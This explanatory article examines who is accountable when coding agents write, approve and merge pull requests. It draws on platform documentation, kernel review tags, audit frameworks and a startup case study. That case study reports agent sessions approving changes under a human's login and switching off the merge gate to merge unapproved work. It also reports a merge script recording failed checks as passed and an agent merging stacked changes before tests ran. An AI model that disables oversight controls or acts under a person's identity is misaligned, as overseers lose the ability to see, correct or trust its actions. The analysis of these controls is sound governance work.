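# Merge approval as accountability for agent-written code changes

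## Pull requests and the rule that whoever merges a change owns it

Most software teams keep their code in a shared store, called a repository, and discourage people from editing the main version directly. A programmer who wants to change something works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the main version. A colleague reads the proposal and approves it or asks for corrections. Someone then merges it, which makes the change part of the software everyone else builds on. Under a widely held rule, the person who approved or merged a change answers for it if it goes wrong, which programmers usually express as "you own it".

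The rule dates from a time when people wrote the code. Much of it now comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit code, run commands and open pull requests with little step-by-step direction. Some agents also review, approve and merge changes.

### One change, from task to production

In an invented example, an online shop's server sends each payment to an outside payment company and stops waiting if it gets no answer within five seconds. Customers complain about failed payments, and Nadia, a developer, gets the task of making the server try again.

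Nadia creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code alone. She edits a dozen lines and saves the edits as a commit, a recorded set of changes with a message describing them. GitHub, the platform where many teams host their code, advises developers to put one complete, isolated change in each commit so that they can undo it later without losing anything else. Nadia then opens a pull request. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, its page shows her and her colleagues a conversation, the commits, the results of automated checks, the diff (the lines the change adds, removes or alters) and a box showing what still blocks a merge.

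The pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), a series of automated builds and tests, which all pass. Tom, another developer, reads the diff, asks why the server retries once instead of three times, gets an answer, and approves the change. Ines, who is handling releases that week, merges it, and an automated process deploys the new code to the live servers.

That evening the shop charges some customers twice. The payment company had collected the first payment but took six seconds to respond, and the server treated the delay as a failure and sent the payment again. The tests had missed this because their stand-in for the payment company responded either immediately or never. Ines reverts the change by merging a second change that undoes it, and the shop refunds the customers.

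Ines could merge the change only because it had passed the merge gate, the set of conditions that the platform enforces before a merge. According to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*, common conditions are one approval from another collaborator and passing CI. GitHub's current documentation says only that some repositories require an approving review, although its 2025 article *Code review in the age of AI* recalls that the merge button of 2008 "refused to light up" without a thumbs up from another developer. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents and the platform controls around them with the suppliers' contract terms. They inferred that the approval requirement is off by default.

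### The same change with an agent

Now suppose Nadia gives the task to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. She becomes the operator, the person who sets the task and on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent creates the branch, writes the code and commits it under its own name, with Nadia as co-author. It opens the pull request as a draft, which cannot be merged yet.

This time CI does not start automatically. By default, someone with write access must first click "Approve and run workflows", because the automated jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells that person to inspect the changes before clicking. The platform can enforce only the click, as Farrag and Saber point out, so someone who has not read the changes can still start the jobs. Nadia may also approve the pull request, but if the repository requires approvals, hers does not count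 towards the required number, so Tom still has to approve. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and Ines merges it, as before.

Under these defaults, an agent writes the code, but people still assign the task, start the tests and merge the change. Where the repository requires an approval, a second person still gives it.

Administrators can remove further human checks. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets CI run on the agent's changes without a person's approval, which gives faster feedback but somewhat less security. Six months later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's reviewing function can give an approval that counts towards the required number. A required approval therefore no longer implies that a person gave it. The feature is in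 preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files. GitHub did not say whether it extends to pull requests from Copilot's own agent.

Other suppliers require human action at different points. Farrag and Saber found that the documentation for Devin, Cognition's agent, recommends human review before a merge but does not enforce it, while Devin's hosted deployment feature requires the user's explicit approval for every deployment. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, has an automatic mode that by default blocks the merge of a pull request no human has approved, until a person retries the action by hand. Outside that mode, its documentation only advises people to review changes first.

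### Who owns the double payment

Programmers who say that somebody must own a change do not all have the same somebody in mind.

Some sources hold the pull request's author responsible for the change. The blog post *Your code is your responsibility, even if AI wrote it* treats opening a pull request as a declaration that the person opening it fully understands the code and has the legal right to submit it. When an agent wrote the code, that person is normally the agent's operator. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, also holds the developer who creates the pull request responsible, but requires them only to understand the change, its effects and its risks, not to know every line. Bakker adds that reviews should not be a gate for checking whether colleagues did their job, and that a team with enough trust and good automated checks can merge many changes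 without further review. On that view, an approver has little responsibility for the change, and often there is no approver.

Others also count the approver as an owner. Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers for *Accountability in Code Review*, then ran four focus groups in which developers reviewed code together. One participant said that once he had approved a change he was "also on the line", meaning that he shared ownership of it with the author.

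GitHub says in a 2025 article that when a model writes part of the code, the developer who hits "Merge" is still accountable. The team behind Claude Code puts the rule more briefly as "You land it, you own it", where "land" means merge. But GitHub also says in the article that developers are responsible for code once they commit it. GitHub's two statements agree only when the same person commits and merges the code.

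The last candidate is the team. In *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), an earlier interview study by Alami and Ernst, engineers said they answered individually to their organisation for the quality of their code, but one engineer felt accountable for the whole of the software. The later study describes accountability shifting during review from the author alone to the author and reviewers together, and in practice to the wider team. Many repositories also name code owners, people or teams whose approval the platform requires for changes to a given part of the code. Whether code owners are also accountable for those changes afterwards depends on each team's custom.

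Applied to the shop, the versions come out like this:

| Version of the rule | Nadia writes the code | An agent writes it for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| The author or operator owns it | Nadia | Nadia, however much of it she read |
| The approver owns it | Tom | Tom, or no person at all if an AI reviewer gave the approval |
| The person who merges owns it | Ines | Ines |
| The team or code owner owns it | The payments team | The payments team |

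Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analysed answers from 242 respondents, most of them in Germany and recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts. Users and non-users of coding agents overwhelmingly agreed that developers must be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. The survey does not settle which of Nadia, Tom and Ines should be accountable, because all three are developers.

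Bovens's 2007 article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, discusses this difficulty as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. One remedy is to hold the whole organisation to account, and another is to start with whoever is at the top. A third is to hold any one member accountable for everything, which Bovens thinks suits only special cases such as small bodies of equals. A payments team of five might qualify as such a body, unlike a department of two hundred. On moral grounds, he prefers to judge each person by what they actually contributed rather than by their formal position.

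"Whoever merges owns it" fails the test for individual accountability, though it appears to meet it. The rule holds Ines responsible because of her position in the workflow: she merged the change after two colleagues had already looked at it. The rule probably appeals to people because the platform logs who merged, so nobody has to reconstruct who knew what.

### What "own" covers

Suppose the shop settles on Ines anyway. She could still reasonably ask what she has taken on, because "own" runs four things together.

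Owning a change can mean four things. The first is a duty to check it beforehand. Somebody should have asked what happens when the payment company answers late. The second is a duty to explain afterwards why the server retried and why nobody saw the danger. The third is a duty to repair, which covers the revert, the refunds and a correct second attempt. The fourth is liability to blame or sanction, from a reprimand to a loss of standing among colleagues. In the shop, these fall on different people. Tom was well placed to check, Nadia can explain, and Ines did the first repair. Perhaps nobody gets the blame, because many companies hold blameless postmortems, which are written incident analyses that look for causes in the system and do not punish individuals for honest mistakes.

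Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, draws similar distinctions for academic peer review and journalism. Ye wants institutions to pick out the decisions that need a clear human owner, someone who can give the reasons, stands by the result, answers objections and sees that mistakes get fixed. Accountability, for Ye, goes far beyond assigning blame. The fear behind the proposal is of "unowned judgment", where AI has shaped a decision and nobody is prepared to stand behind it. Ye's argument rests on two illustrative cases and neither involves code, but an approval is a judgement of much the same kind. One difference is that a team can often revert a bad merge within minutes, which makes the duty to repair lighter than it is for a published falsehood. (The customers who paid twice may disagree.)

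People can therefore use the same slogan to promise quite different things. Ververs and colleagues also studied the writings of four well-known engineers who took up coding agents early, and all four held themselves fully accountable for the results. Armin Ronacher holds that ownership stays with the human, no matter who or what wrote the code. Simon Willison takes ownership to mean delivering code proven to work. Mitchell Hashimoto has a human make a final judgement before shipping, while Peter Steinberger looks after the architecture and verifies selectively. Hashimoto and Steinberger could both say "I own this" about changes they had examined to very different depths.

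Bovens defines accountability more strictly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to ask questions. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as damage to a reputation, and they need not follow in every case.

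Accountability in this sense comes after the fact, so it doesn't include the duty to check or, strictly, the duty to repair. But Bovens allows that people who expect to be judged adjust their conduct in advance, and the ownership rule seems to depend on this. Tom reads the diff carefully because he expects someone to ask him about it later. If nobody ever asks, and he could face no consequences if they did, then he is not accountable in Bovens's sense, even if the team says that whoever merges a change owns it.

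### Why the rule appealed, and what agents disturb

When people wrote the code, the rule required little that they weren't already doing. Nadia understood her dozen lines because she had to think them through to write them. This was mostly true of other programmers too, though some have long pasted in code they found online. Tom read the diff fresh and independently, so he could catch what she had stopped seeing. Between them, they usually knew enough to explain the change and repair it.

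The engineers whom Alami and colleagues interviewed cared about code quality because of personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation. Review put their reputation at stake because other people saw their work. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) lists knowledge transfer, shared ownership, design feedback and informal mentoring as other uses of review.

Agents most directly weaken the assumption about understanding. Nadia can now submit working code without having thought it through, and what she knows about it depends on how much of it she reads afterwards. The blog post demands full understanding, while Bakker does not require knowledge of every line, so they differ on how much she should read.

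If Nadia has only skimmed the diff, Tom becomes its first careful reader instead of its second. GitHub doesn't count the operator's approval, so two people must be involved wherever approvals are required, but this doesn't ensure that either of them reads the diff. Tom also knows less about the code's author. A reviewer can learn a colleague's strengths and weaknesses over time, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* describes a language model's competence as uneven and partly random.

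Review also involves accountability between author and reviewer. When Alami and colleagues showed their focus groups reviews written by ChatGPT, one participant concluded that with a model as reviewer she alone would be responsible, since nobody can hold the model accountable. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) reports a similar shift, from an obligation towards peers to an obligation towards one's own professional standards. The focus groups were small, took place in early 2024, and considered the model as a reviewer, not as an author. Participants largely praised the reviews but did not trust the model, partly because it could not see the rest of the code, a complaint that may well be outdated. Their point about accountability does not depend on how capable the model is, because even a much better model has no reputation to lose.

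Even the merge may no longer be done by a human. In the subtitle of a 2025 article, GitHub promised that developers would always own the merge button. By September 2026, Farrag and Saber had found a GitHub page describing "agent merge", in which a user instructs a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the platform's rules allow. If the person who merges a change owns it, the owner here is presumably whoever gave the instruction, who may well be the operator.

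## What an approval records

If the approver owns a change, it matters what Tom committed himself to when he approved Nadia's retry code. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* says a reviewer can comment without taking a side, request changes, or approve, which "signals that the changes are ready to merge". GitHub does not define "ready". Tom would have clicked the same button whether he had checked the code and believed that it worked, thought only that a retry was a sensible idea, or had no objection.

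Some organisations have written down what a reviewer's approval is supposed to mean. Google has published much of its review guidance, and Linux kernel developers have a set of standard phrases for reviewers to use. Most of this wording predates coding agents, and "approved" had no single meaning even then.

### What the reviewer asserts

At Google, a reviewer approves a change by marking it LGTM, for "looks good to me". According to Google's book chapter on code review, the reviewer is then confirming that the code does what its author claims and that other engineers can understand it. With an LGTM, Tom would have been confirming that the server retries a failed payment once, as Nadia said. Google's *What to look for in a code review* also asks reviewers to consider edge cases and whether the author's intention is good for users. It asks them to take particular care over code in which several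 things happen at once, because running it seldom exposes the faults. A payment that goes through while the server is giving up on it is close to that kind of fault. Google would have expected Tom to look for it, but his LGTM would not have guaranteed that the code was free of it.

A reviewer can also give an LGTM without being fully satisfied. Google tells reviewers to favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it isn't perfect. The same guidance gives the reviewer "ownership and responsibility" over the code under review, so Google is among those who count the approver as an owner. (The book chapter tells authors that their code belongs to the team once they have checked it in, so Google seems to hold at least two versions of the ownership rule.)

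The Reviewed-by tag is the kernel project's closest equivalent to an LGTM. Kernel developers email each other changes, called patches, and record who vouched for a patch in tags, lines of text that name a person and stay in the project's history. Anyone who offers a Reviewed-by tag makes the "reviewer's statement of oversight". They state that they have carried out a technical review, have sent their concerns to the submitter and are satisfied with the response, and know of no problem that should keep the patch out. They expressly do not guarantee that the patch will work.

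A reviewer could therefore have missed the double payment in Nadia's change and still have truthfully added a Reviewed-by tag. The tag describes the reviewer's work and opinion, so it is false if they never did the review, but not merely because the code later fails.

One of Google's other two required approvals comes from an owner of the relevant part of the code, who must agree that the change belongs there. Owners consider whether the change will be easy to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to maintain it, but Google doesn't require them to check every line. The other approval confirms that the code follows the programming language's style and best practices. It must come from someone with "readability" in that language, a status engineers earn through training. Usually one reviewer gives all three approvals. An author who is an owner and has readability needs only an LGTM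 from one other engineer.

When approval is split between a first reviewer and an owner, the owner can quickly check whether the first reviewer was diligent and concentrate on the health of the wider code. *Minimizing Review Lag Across Time Zones*, a guide for developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, allows an owner to give an LGTM when the overall approach looks good and ask the author to find someone in their own time zone to get the details right. The owner may then approve a change before anyone has read it carefully, relying on a later reviewer to do so.

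The kernel's Acked-by tag is even weaker. The documentation for Gerrit, a code-review tool, reproduces the kernel's wording and describes the tag as a way for someone who neither prepared nor handled a patch, often the maintainer of the affected code, to record approval. It is supposed to show that they have "at least reviewed the patch". But a paragraph added to the Linux kernel documentation in 2025 lets a maintainer use the tag to mean that they are content for a patch to land, without having reviewed it as thoroughly as a Reviewed-by would imply. An important user of the code may give one because they like the general approach, without any technical review, which is hard to reconcile with "at least reviewed".

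Ojeda explained in the patch that added the paragraph to the *docs* (2025) that people sometimes misunderstood the Acked-by tag. Experienced developers had also disagreed about it. In 2019 the kernel developer Mauro Carvalho Chehab wrote that he assumed an Acked-by came from a maintainer, because he expected everyone else to send a different tag. Ts'o replied in *Keeping reviews meaningful* (2019) that the documentation did not exactly match those expectations.

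Under the Linux kernel's *Sign your work*, anyone who adds a Signed-off-by line to a patch certifies that they wrote it or otherwise have the right to pass it on as open source. Everyone who forwards the patch towards the main code can add a sign-off without claiming that it works. Reviewers at Google and on GitHub make no such legal claim when they approve a change.

| Statement | Correctness | Design or fit | Right to submit | Consent to the change |
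|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGTM (Google) | The code does what its author claims | Others can understand it | No | Yes |
| Owner approval (Google) | Mostly left to the LGTM | It belongs in this part of the code | No | Yes |
| Readability approval (Google) | No | It follows the language's style and practices | No | Yes, on style |
| Approve (GitHub) | Not defined | Not defined | No | Yes |
| Reviewed-by (kernel) | No known serious problem, and no warranty | It is an appropriate change to the kernel | No | Yes |
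| Acked-by (kernel) | Not necessarily | Often only the general approach | No | Yes |
| Signed-off-by (kernel) | No | No | Yes | Not by itself |

Until recently, the kernel's developers had little reason to ask whether a reviewer had to be human. In May 2026, a bot posted a Reviewed-by tag to one of their mailing lists. In the thread *Stop false review statements* (2026), Krzysztof Kozlowski objected that a bot cannot make the reviewer's statement. Guenter Roeck asked which rule established this, since the policy he knew of covered AI contributions but not AI reviews. Kozlowski replied that the statement begins "I state that", and a tool cannot use the first person.

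Kozlowski's patch to the *docs* (2026) then specified that a reviewer is a person, on the ground that tools can't make statements or take responsibility for a review. The patch entered the documentation on 25 May, according to the Linux kernel change log. In the discussion of the patch (see also Brown, 2026), Vlastimil Babka agreed that the tag is for people, whether or not they use a tool to help them. He added that the project's test robot does not put a Tested-by tag on every change in which it finds no bugs. GitHub, by contrast, lets administrators count Copilot's approvals. It attaches so little meaning to an approval that it could do this without redefining the word.

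### What the platform stores

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, a case study of approvals at a London financial-technology startup, lists what GitHub records when someone approves a pull request: an account, a revision, a state and a time. The account is the login that submitted the review, and the revision is the exact version of the code, identified by its latest commit. The state shows whether the review was an approval and whether it has since lapsed. For Nadia's change, GitHub would have recorded that Tom's account approved a particular commit at, say, 2:12.

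Companies may also keep GitHub's audit log, a list of events across the organisation, but it contains less about each review. Farrag and Saber found a field that marks whether an AI agent performed an action, but none for the state of a submitted review or for what the reviewer assessed. Someone working from that log alone could tell that Tom had reviewed the change, but not whether he had approved it.

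Neither record shows which lines Tom read, what he understood, or whether he tried the code himself. Readers can't safely infer this from the published guidance either. Google expects reviewers to look at every line assigned to them but usually lets them decide whether to run the change. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* also calls for reading every changed line, but when stakeholders review the change too, reviewers need not run the code unless that helps them understand it. A conscientious reviewer may therefore approve a change without ever seeing the software work.

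Google suggests that reviewers who read only part of a change say in a comment which parts they read. It also allows them to skim some data files and generated code, but not a function or class that a person wrote. In such guides, "generated code" normally means the predictable output of a tool, so this exception probably doesn't cover an agent's diff.

Google's own tools generate some code changes in bulk. Google asks reviewers of these changes to raise only concerns specific to their own code, because the process behind the changes has already been reviewed. Designated reviewers, who can approve changes anywhere in the codebase, handle the low-risk ones. A reviewer who gives an LGTM to one of these changes vouches for less than one who gives it to a colleague's work, and a later reader can see the difference only by knowing how the change was made.

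Comments are often better evidence of review than the approval itself. Tom asked why the server retried once instead of three times, so he had evidently read that part and thought about it. If he had asked nothing, his approval would look the same. A reviewer who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing to say leaves the same record as one who never opens the diff, except perhaps for the time of the approval, which shows only when they clicked.

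### Conditions and later edits

Reviewers often approve code that they still want changed. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* calls this "LGTM With Comments" and recommends it particularly when the author and reviewer are in different time zones, because otherwise the author might wait a whole day just for the approval. It also tells reviewers to spend enough time on a review to be certain that their LGTM means the code meets Google's standards, but a reviewer who approves with comments is vouching for changes the author hasn't made yet.

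Google requires the author to resolve every open comment before committing the change. According to Google's *Critique*, a chapter on the company's review tool, the author can do so by changing the code or by replying and marking the comment as resolved. So the author may decide whether the reviewer's condition has been met. If Tom had approved Nadia's change on GitHub with the comment "once there is a test for a slow reply", his approval would have counted immediately, before anyone had written the test. Teams can block a merge until somebody resolves every review conversation, but that person can mark a conversation as resolved without meeting the condition.

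The reverse problem is the stale approval, where someone changes the code after the reviewer has approved it. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that if a team turns on both required reviews and the dismissal of stale approvals, GitHub cancels the approval whenever someone adds a commit that modifies the code, and requires a new review. Farrag and Saber infer that the dismissal setting is off by default. With it off, Nadia could add twenty lines after Tom's approval and Ines could merge them. An investigator could later notice that Tom had approved an earlier revision, but the merge gate would not have stopped the merge.

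The two practices work against each other. If GitHub is set to dismiss stale approvals, it cancels Tom's approval when Nadia makes the correction he asked for, and he has to approve again. He may read the new lines carefully, or he may feel that he has already reviewed the change and approve again without reading much of the new code. Requiring the second approval is still probably better than letting twenty unseen lines through, at least for code that handles payments.

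Kernel developers leave more of this to the submitter, who should explain in the patch's change notes why they dropped someone's tag. Kozlowski's earlier patch to the *docs* (2025) extended the rule to Acked-by tags and added that submitters should rarely remove those, because they are a weaker form of approval. This makes sense, since a maintainer who accepted the general approach presumably still accepts it after a few lines change, whereas someone who checked those lines has not checked the new ones. GitHub has only one kind of approval, so its setting has to cancel both people's approvals or neither.

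### How auditors and security frameworks read it

Outside the team, people mostly use approvals as evidence that a company controls changes to its software. Many companies that handle other firms' data seek a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines their controls. As Manji describes it, the criterion on changes, CC8.1, calls for an organisation to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but does not prescribe review by two people. A company that requires a second reviewer to meet the criterion has therefore chosen that control itself. Manji's company, for example, chose to use an approval from someone other than the author, along with a passing automated check, as its evidence.

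Once a company has made that choice, an auditor can ask of any change who approved it, whether the checks ran first, and whether anything reached the product by another route. The last question matters because GitHub lets repository owners and administrators merge a pull request without an approving review. The auditor can answer much of this from platform records. Those records can't show whether the reviewer did a good job, but at least by Manji's account, CC8.1 doesn't require them to.

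An auditor would usually treat the approval as evidence of separation of duties, the control under which nobody can both make a change and authorise it. This control is a better defence against dishonesty than against error. Suppose Nadia wanted to divert payments to her own bank account. She couldn't be sure that Tom would skim her diff, so even a reviewer who is only sometimes careful might deter her. That uncertainty doesn't prevent mistakes she doesn't know she is making. To catch one of those, Tom has to read that particular diff carefully.

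SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software from tampering between its source code and its users, goes further than CC8.1. One of its source code requirements is that two trusted persons must agree to a change. Nadia and Tom would presumably satisfy it, since she wrote the change and he approved it. But Farrag and Saber point out that SLSA, like the related tools in-toto and Sigstore, can establish that a step took place and which named identity performed it, not that a person reviewed the change. The organisation decides whom to trust, and the evidence shows that those people's accounts acted.

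### What reviewers were finding before agents

These gaps in the record would matter less if approvals had reliably followed a thorough search for bugs, but researchers doubted that they did long before agents wrote much code. Farrag and Saber summarise several older studies, including one in which Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft into nine categories. Defects came fourth, at 14% of comments, behind code improvements at 29%. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka and colleagues, reports that about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects, while at least 50% gave feedback on maintainability.

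Their title claims more than those percentages can support. They are shares of comments, so they don't show how many bugs the reviewers caught or missed. A single comment about a double payment may matter more than fifty about variable names, and if authors had already tested their code well, there may have been few defects left to mention. The figures do show what reviewers wrote about. They fit Google's account in the book chapter, which calls correctness an obvious benefit of review but puts more weight on whether other people can understand the code, both now and later.

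Review at Google was also quick. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) drew on 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. In Farrag and Saber's summary, more than 80% of changes needed at most one round of resolving comments, and authors committed 70% of them within 24 hours of sending them out. Reviewers weren't necessarily careless, since Google asks for small changes, generally of no more than about 200 lines, which a competent colleague can read properly in an afternoon. Still, the typical approval recorded one person's fairly brief look at a small piece of code.

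McIntosh and colleagues came closer to measuring whether review made a difference. They studied three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications; VTK, for scientific visualisation; and ITK, for medical images. Components had more defects after release when reviewers had participated little in their changes, including when someone approved changes without discussion. This is some of the best evidence that the effort behind an approval matters, but it shows only a correlation. A neglected component might have both few reviewers and many bugs, and a reviewer who didn't comment may still have read the change carefully.

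These studies cover a handful of organisations, and the Microsoft and Google figures are each internal to one company. The studies don't report how often approved changes fail. But they are evidence against treating an approval as proof that someone searched for bugs and found none, even before agents wrote code, when Nadia would have written every line herself.

### What the shop can conclude about Tom

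The shop knows that Tom had the chance to object to a particular version of the retry code and accepted it, which is enough to justify asking him why. Before saying that he considered the case where a payment company takes six seconds to answer, or that he was negligent if he didn't, the shop would also need his comments, his own account of what he did, and some agreed idea of what he was supposed to check.

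A written definition would help with the last of these. If the shop had told its reviewers, as Google does, that they should understand all the code they review, Tom could not fairly say he had only meant that he liked the idea. He would have to say either that he had met the standard and missed the problem, which happens to good reviewers, or that he had approved the change without meeting it. The shop still could not tell from GitHub which answer was true, but it would know what it was asking Tom, and he would have known what his approval meant when he gave it.

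## Agents that approve and merge through a person's account

GitHub records that Tom's account approved the change, but a coding agent can run under a developer's login, so an agent using Tom's login could have submitted the approval. If one did, the shop can't ask Tom what he meant by the approval, because he didn't give it.

Manji, the technical lead at Bashi AI, measured how often this happened through his own account. The London startup offers approvals as its evidence for a SOC 2 audit. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, it merged 263 pull requests into its main branch, excluding routine bot updates. All 263 had the required approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them (27%), the only such approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

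### How the agents came to share a login

Bashi AI's software helps credit funds assess borrowers. Three people build it: Manji and two engineers, whom he calls E1 and E2. All their agents ran on Claude Code.

Manji directed many agent sessions at once, each starting from a written brief. One session tracked the work and ran the merges. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, while others wrote code. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used his login, which also had permission to change the merge gate's rules, and the engineers' sessions used theirs.

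Agents routinely submitted approvals. The reviewing session usually ran a script that confirmed every check had passed on the latest revision and then approved the change in Manji's name. GitHub recorded an approval from someone other than the author, which was all the gate required.

To find these approvals, Manji compared GitHub's records with the transcripts that Claude Code saves of each session. He searched about 2,240 session files for commands that approved or merged a pull request, and matched each one to the event GitHub logged soon after it. He then checked 30 matches by hand and found one mistake, a merge matched to the wrong agent command. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the saved ones went back only to 14 September, although the study covers all 786 pull requests merged since 21 July.

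Agents were involved in most of those. An explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, appeared on 229. Manji attributed another 428 to agents because they came from his account. He could check 342 of these against the transcripts, and an agent session had opened 330 of them.

### The core gate property

Manji wanted a test of each merge that didn't rely on GitHub having enforced the rules. He calls it the core gate property. For any merged pull request, it works like this:

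1. Find the last commit in the pull request before the merge. This is the head, the exact revision that went in.
2. Find the approvals that other accounts gave before the merge. Ignore any that GitHub or a person dismissed, and any that the same reviewer replaced with a later review.
3. At least one remaining approval must name the head.
4. Find the runs of the required check on the head that started before the merge, and take the latest.
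5. That run must have succeeded, and must have finished before the merge.

Manji's worked example is a pull request from an engineer's account that changed 922 lines, with agent markers on its four commits. The required check passed. A script then updated the branch from the main code, which added a new head commit, so the earlier check no longer counted. The other engineer's account approved the new head, the check ran again and passed, and Manji's account merged the change about 40 seconds later. The merge has the property. If the approval had come just before the update and nobody had renewed it, the merge would have failed at step 3, even with the same reviewer and the same 922 lines.

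Where GitHub enforces both rules, every merge should have the property automatically. Recomputing it is useful for finding merges that the enforcement missed.

| Period | Merges, excluding the bot's | Approved on the merged revision | Check passed on the merged revision | Had the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
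| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

The low figure for the setup period is less of a concern because the company had not yet adopted the rule as its control. Administrators could merge without an approval and mostly did, but the tests passed on nearly all of those changes.

The 71 merges are included in the last row, where the gate appears to work perfectly on the main branch. In 57 of them, the change also carried agent markers, so one agent had helped build it and another had submitted the only approval. On GitHub, each of these changes looked like one engineer's work approved by another.

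### What the 71 approvals leave unknown

Manji says he made some of the decisions on those 71 changes himself, and a session passed them on. He left the other decisions to sessions that he had told to review the changes critically. He didn't record which were which, so nobody can now work out how many decisions were his.

Suppose Tom reads Nadia's retry code, decides that it's fine, and tells his agent to approve it. Tom has made the decision, and the agent only submits it. Now suppose he tells the agent to go through Nadia's pull requests and approve the good ones. GitHub would store the same approval either way. If customers then paid twice, Tom could explain the first approval by describing what he had read, but he could explain the second only by saying why he had trusted the agent.

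GitHub therefore records which account acted, but not which person had the authority to decide. The transcripts also identify the session that submitted the approval, but they don't show who decided either. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, requires logs to distinguish agents from the users they act for, and delegated decisions from autonomous ones, but Bashi AI's records made neither distinction.

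Agents also did most of the merging. From 28 September, Manji's account made 317 of the 332 merges that weren't the bot's. Agent sessions or their scripts triggered 310 of those 317, and Manji found no command for the other seven.

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) studied 29,585 pull requests in public repositories, mostly from the middle of 2025, and found 54 that an automated account had merged. In 33 of these, a human had completed a review first, so the automated account had probably just carried out a human's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and Chung and Hassan couldn't tell from the logs whether someone had set up an automatic merge or an agent had acted on its own.

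At Bashi AI, an agent may have decided to make a merge that is recorded under a person's name. This weakens one of Chung and Hassan's main findings, that authority to merge remained almost exclusively human. They identified agents by GitHub's "bot" label or by words such as "copilot" in the login, so they would have counted every merge from Manji's account as human. The practice may have been rare in public repositories in 2025, but their data can't rule it out.

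The other 192 merges in the enforced period relied on an engineer's approval. Manji doesn't claim that humans alone made those decisions, because he had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. The 71 are the cases where he could show that an agent had submitted the approval, so the true number could be higher.

### The merges that lacked evidence

Some merges lacked a valid approval or check because agents had switched the gate off. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule. A few days later, during emergency security work, scripts repeatedly suspended enforcement, each time for a single merge, and restored it straight afterwards. Every change to the gate that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session using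 his login.

Of the 59 merges in the transition period, 18 were made without prior approval. Fourteen of these were approved afterward, and four never were. Manji counts 17 of the 18 as violations of the company's control, though he made most of them under a recorded emergency exception, which an auditor might treat more leniently than an unexplained bypass. The other merge went into a working branch that the control didn't cover.

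Four of the 18 also lacked a passing check. The required check had failed on three, and no run had started before the merge on the fourth. After a person or program re-ran a failed job, the merge script read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the required check, and the change log recorded all four merges as having passed. With enforcement off, the script was the only safeguard left. Manji has since changed the script to read the required check on the exact revision.

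The six failures in the enforced period happened because an agent merged pull requests before the tests had run. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the one below it, with only the bottom one aimed at the main branch. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, starting at the top and merging each into the one below. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so when the agent merged that one in turn, its approval was for an old revision and no check had run on the new one. The agent merged one of them at 17:16:56, and the first check on the merged revision started at 17:27:29.

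GitHub didn't stop this because the company had protected only its main and production branches. The combined change of 1,325 lines across 56 files still had to enter the main branch through the bottom pull request, where GitHub cancelled the old approval. The engineer approved again and the check passed before the merge. Manji thinks it is reasonable to gate only the combined change, and that seems right. But GitHub's history lists Manji himself as merging seven pull requests in under a minute, six of them on stale approvals, and the engineer's final approval doesn't show how closely they read the combined version.

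These weaknesses existed long before coding agents. People already shared logins and wrote faulty scripts, and a person can run a loop of merges as quickly as an agent can. In Manji's view, agents changed how often the weaknesses mattered.

### What the two engineers read

Manji surveyed E1 and E2 separately after the study period. Asked whether they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests, E1 answered 3 out of 5 and E2 answered 4. E1 explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

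E1 also used agents to review changes. The agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and E1 checked their findings and the final text before deciding whether to post it. E1 decided whether to block a change but left most of the line-by-line reading to the agents. An approval from E1 therefore meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. That is reasonable if the team knows what the approval means, but it is weaker than Google's standard, and someone who checks an agent's findings may never notice what the agent missed.

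Neither engineer was confident that they knew whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request. E1 rated their confidence 2 out of 5, and E2 rated theirs 3. E1 said it made no difference to the review.

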